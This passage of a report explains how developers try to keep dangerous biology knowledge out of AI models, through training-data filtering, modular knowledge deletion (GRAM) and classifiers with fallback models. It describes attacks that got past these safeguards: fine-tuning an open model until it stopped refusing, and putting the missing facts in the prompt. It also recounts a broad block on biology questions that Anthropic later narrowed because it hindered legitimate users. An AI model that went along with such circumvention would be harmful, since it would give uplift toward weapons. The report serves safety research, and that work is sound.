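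They compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a list of rules, did best on a set of test documents, but it would have been too expensive to run on all the training data. They used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which did almost as well.

Chen and colleagues also tried using Sonnet as a second check on the documents that the small model flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained without a filter. They suggested that real training documents differed from their test documents, which language models had written, and that the meaning of "harmful" might be too subtle to capture in a short set of rules.

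With the small model as the only filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Anthropic called this a 33 per cent reduction because it measured the scores from the 25 per cent that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Its scores on harmless tests, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not fall significantly.

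If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know an answer, it knew about 12 per cent of the answers before filtering and 8 per cent after. The experiment shows that a filter can reduce harmful knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere, but results from a model that knew so little are a poor guide to how filtering would affect a leading one. Chen and colleagues also gave no separate score for biology and left retraining for future work.

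### Matching removal to the 2023 findings

WMDP questions are closest to the simplest kind of help in the 2023 reports, which is recalling a fact. The table shows what removing knowledge might do about each kind.

| What the model did | Should removal help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled obscure facts | Yes, especially if few documents contain them | O'Brien and colleagues brought biology scores close to chance; Chen and colleagues found a small fall |
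| Gathered scattered facts | Partly, if the filter catches enough of the pieces | No direct test in these experiments |
| Explained facts to novices | Partly, since the model has less to explain but can still explain a text the user provides | Filtered models could use a supplied text; no test with novices |
| Criticised plans | Uncertain, since general knowledge may be enough | No direct test in these experiments |
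| Used search or other tools | Not much, if the tools find the missing facts | With the right text in the prompt, filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one |

Removal works best against recall, because a model can easily fail to learn a fact that appears in only a few documents. If the ginger biscuit recipe is on one forum page, removing that page is enough, but if 500 food blogs have copied it, the filter has to find nearly all of them.

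It is harder to stop a model from gathering scattered information. If a forum page, an interview and a video comment each hold part of the recipe, a filter that looks for recipes might remove only the forum page. The model would then have an incomplete recipe, which may stop a beginner, but a competent baker could guess the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a test that bears on both explanation and the use of tools. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be difficult for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right abstract.

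This test made the task easier than a real search would be, because the researchers had already found the right text. A model with little knowledge of a subject may choose poor search terms or rely on the wrong papers. O'Brien and colleagues also argued that if a search tool can find the information, the model would add little, because the user could search for it directly. That is a fair point about finding facts, but it is less convincing about explaining them, because a beginner who finds a technical paper may still need help to understand it.

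Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using dangerous text in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommended combining it with filtering. But no combination they tested resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

Search tools have become more important since 2023. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that web browsing had substantially raised models' scores on tests of biological risk in earlier OpenAI work. In the 2023 chemistry test, GPT-4 got much of the specific information from its tools. A filter would probably have made little difference to that test, unless the model had needed the missing knowledge to choose its next step.

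Removing dangerous knowledge may do least to stop a model from criticizing plans. Much of what GPT-4 told its testers about acquiring equipment and materials concerned business and export rules, which a filter for dangerous biology would not remove. Even criticizing the science might require only ordinary biology, not the knowledge that was removed.

None of these experiments tested whether people did worse with a filtered model. The laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners using unfiltered models, so filtering might have made little difference to them. It could matter more in written planning, where newer models have helped trained biologists considerably. But that help probably combines recall, explanation and criticism, and nobody has measured how much of it would remain if the facts were removed from the model.

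### What legitimate biology could lose

O'Brien and colleagues found little damage to knowledge of ordinary biology, but they measured this with high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics, the subjects a vaccine researcher would care about most, because both overlap so much with WMDP. Earlier unlearning results suggest that this omission matters, since virology scores collapsed while general scores barely changed.

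Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering out one subject can also weaken a model in neighbouring subjects. They measured how improbable the correct answers were according to the model, so a higher number means worse performance. In their largest model, filtering out medical text raised this number by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and only 0.03 for general subjects. Their filter removed 20 per cent of the training text, so a narrower one would probably do less harm. Chen and colleagues likewise found that when they made their filter too strict, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

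The underlying difficulty is that research on a cure often requires knowledge of the harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect people from, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from components of snake venom. A filter that removed everything about how the venom works would also remove part of the drug's history and pharmacology.

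O'Brien and colleagues did not try to settle which knowledge should be removed. They used WMDP as their target and acknowledged that a real developer would face many unclear cases. But they were surprised by how much harmless text they could remove without obvious damage to the model, and concluded that removing too little was the more common danger. They expected better filters to give the same protection while removing far fewer documents.

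They also suggested that, because the models could use missing facts supplied in a prompt, a developer could leave sensitive knowledge out of a hosted model and keep it in a separate database. Only approved researchers could connect the model to the database. The developer would not have to train a second model, although a model that consults papers is probably not quite as good as one that has learned the subject in training.

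Another reply is to put the knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method for doing this that Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio. Anthropic called ordinary filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants one model with advanced virology knowledge and another without it has to train both.

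GRAM adds separate groups of artificial neurons to every layer of the model, with one group for each sensitive subject. When the model reads ordinary text, training adjusts its weights in the usual way. When it reads about virology, training changes only the virology group and leaves the rest alone. The knowledge therefore builds up in that group, which the developer can delete for the public and keep for a vaccine laboratory. Four subjects that can each be on or off give

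2⁴ = 16

versions of the model from one training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a test on a model with 800 million weights, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. Deleting a group removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did and did not reduce general performance. The models also resisted retraining about as well as filtered ones. Results were similar in models with up to 5 billion weights.

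These results are promising, but they measure only how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed useful or dangerous tasks. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any Claude model and was not sure it ever would. It also warned that some dangerous abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. For example, deleting the virology group will not be enough if a model can infer the missing virology from ordinary cell biology.

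### What OpenAI filtered

In 2023, OpenAI described a filter for erotic text in GPT-4's training data but none for text about weapons. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), the company reported that it had also filtered out data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with hateful and violent material, using its existing moderation tools and safety classifiers.

OpenAI still thought most effective safeguards came after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". It described the filters as an additional layer of defence, but didn't say how many documents they removed or how much less GPT-4o knew as a result.

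Filtering may suit weapons knowledge better than erotic or hateful text, because a model can produce offensive text without precise information. O'Brien and colleagues noted that other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. They suspected that filtering works better for exact scientific facts, which come from a small share of the documents.

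A year after GPT-4o, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with open weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filters and that this filtering focused especially on "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Wallace and colleagues reported that the company had also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

Wallace and colleagues then tested what a capable attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and also trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser. On a long-answer test about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused, while the altered version beat the experts' score. The altered model was still worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and OpenAI had judged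 o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk.

To see whether training on less biology text had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biology text. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general scores would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

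Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online notes, that it was difficult to reconcile the result from Wallace and colleagues with the positive results from his team and Anthropic. But the experiments were quite different. Wallace and colleagues described a difference in the amount of biology text between the two models they compared, but the models probably differed in many other ways too. A model that is trained on a fact 50 times instead of 100 will probably still learn it. Their comparison is therefore good evidence against relying on a moderate reduction, but much weaker evidence against a thorough filter.

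Outsiders cannot check how thorough any company's filter is. O'Brien and colleagues found that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content, but that no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

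### Refusals and classifiers on hosted models

For their hosted models, developers have mostly described stronger versions of the safeguards they used in 2023. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said its models would refuse openly harmful requests and give only general answers to dual-use ones, without step-by-step instructions or detailed help with laboratory problems. Automated monitors would block suspicious answers, and human reviewers would look at some cases. OpenAI also planned to give approved institutions access to more helpful versions. The plan did not mention filtering training data, although OpenAI had already done this for GPT-4o.

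Anthropic later explained that its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were aimed narrowly at certain tasks in weapons development. In 2026, it took a much broader approach with Claude Fable 5, launching the model with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. Users who asked one got an answer from Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a "fallback".

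Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with ordinary questions. It chose a broad block because it judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company may have filtered some of Fable 5's training data, but any such filtering did not make the model safe enough to release without other safeguards.

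On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice, made new training examples and retrained the classifier. After the update, Fable 5 could answer more everyday questions, such as what a blood test result means.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it was working on ways to give trusted researchers access. The 85 per cent figure measures convenience more than safety. Anthropic published no figure for how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers missed, and said only that the new one would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research.

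The update does show an advantage of classifiers over removal. Anthropic corrected an overly broad block within several weeks without changing Fable 5 itself. If it had removed the same range of biology from the training data, correcting the mistake would have required teaching the model the missing material or repeating pretraining. The broad block greatly hindered legitimate biologists in the meantime, but Anthropic could undo much of that harm.

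### Why open models need a different approach

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't make this kind of correction or send suspicious questions to a weaker model. Gaps in the model's knowledge are among the few safeguards that remain after someone downloads it, so filtering is more attractive for open models, even if it is expensive and imprecise.

Developers of open biological models have already filtered their training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. These specialised models have many uses that don't involve viruses, so their developers may lose less by filtering than the developer of a general chatbot would.

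But attackers also have the most freedom to undo the filter when a model is open. O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, even though an attacker can retrain the model or put the missing information in a prompt. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will stop working as models become more capable.

Hosted models need filtering less, but could still benefit from it. In its 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that its protection was weaker against threats that require only "relatively small amounts of guidance". One such threat is a trained biologist who lacks only two or three facts. If those facts are rare enough to remove cleanly, filtering could help, at least when the model cannot find them with a search tool.

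Anthropic also listed theft of the weights as one way an attacker might get lasting help from a model, though it considered this unlikely. If the weights were stolen, a filter would still offer some protection, as it does for an open model.
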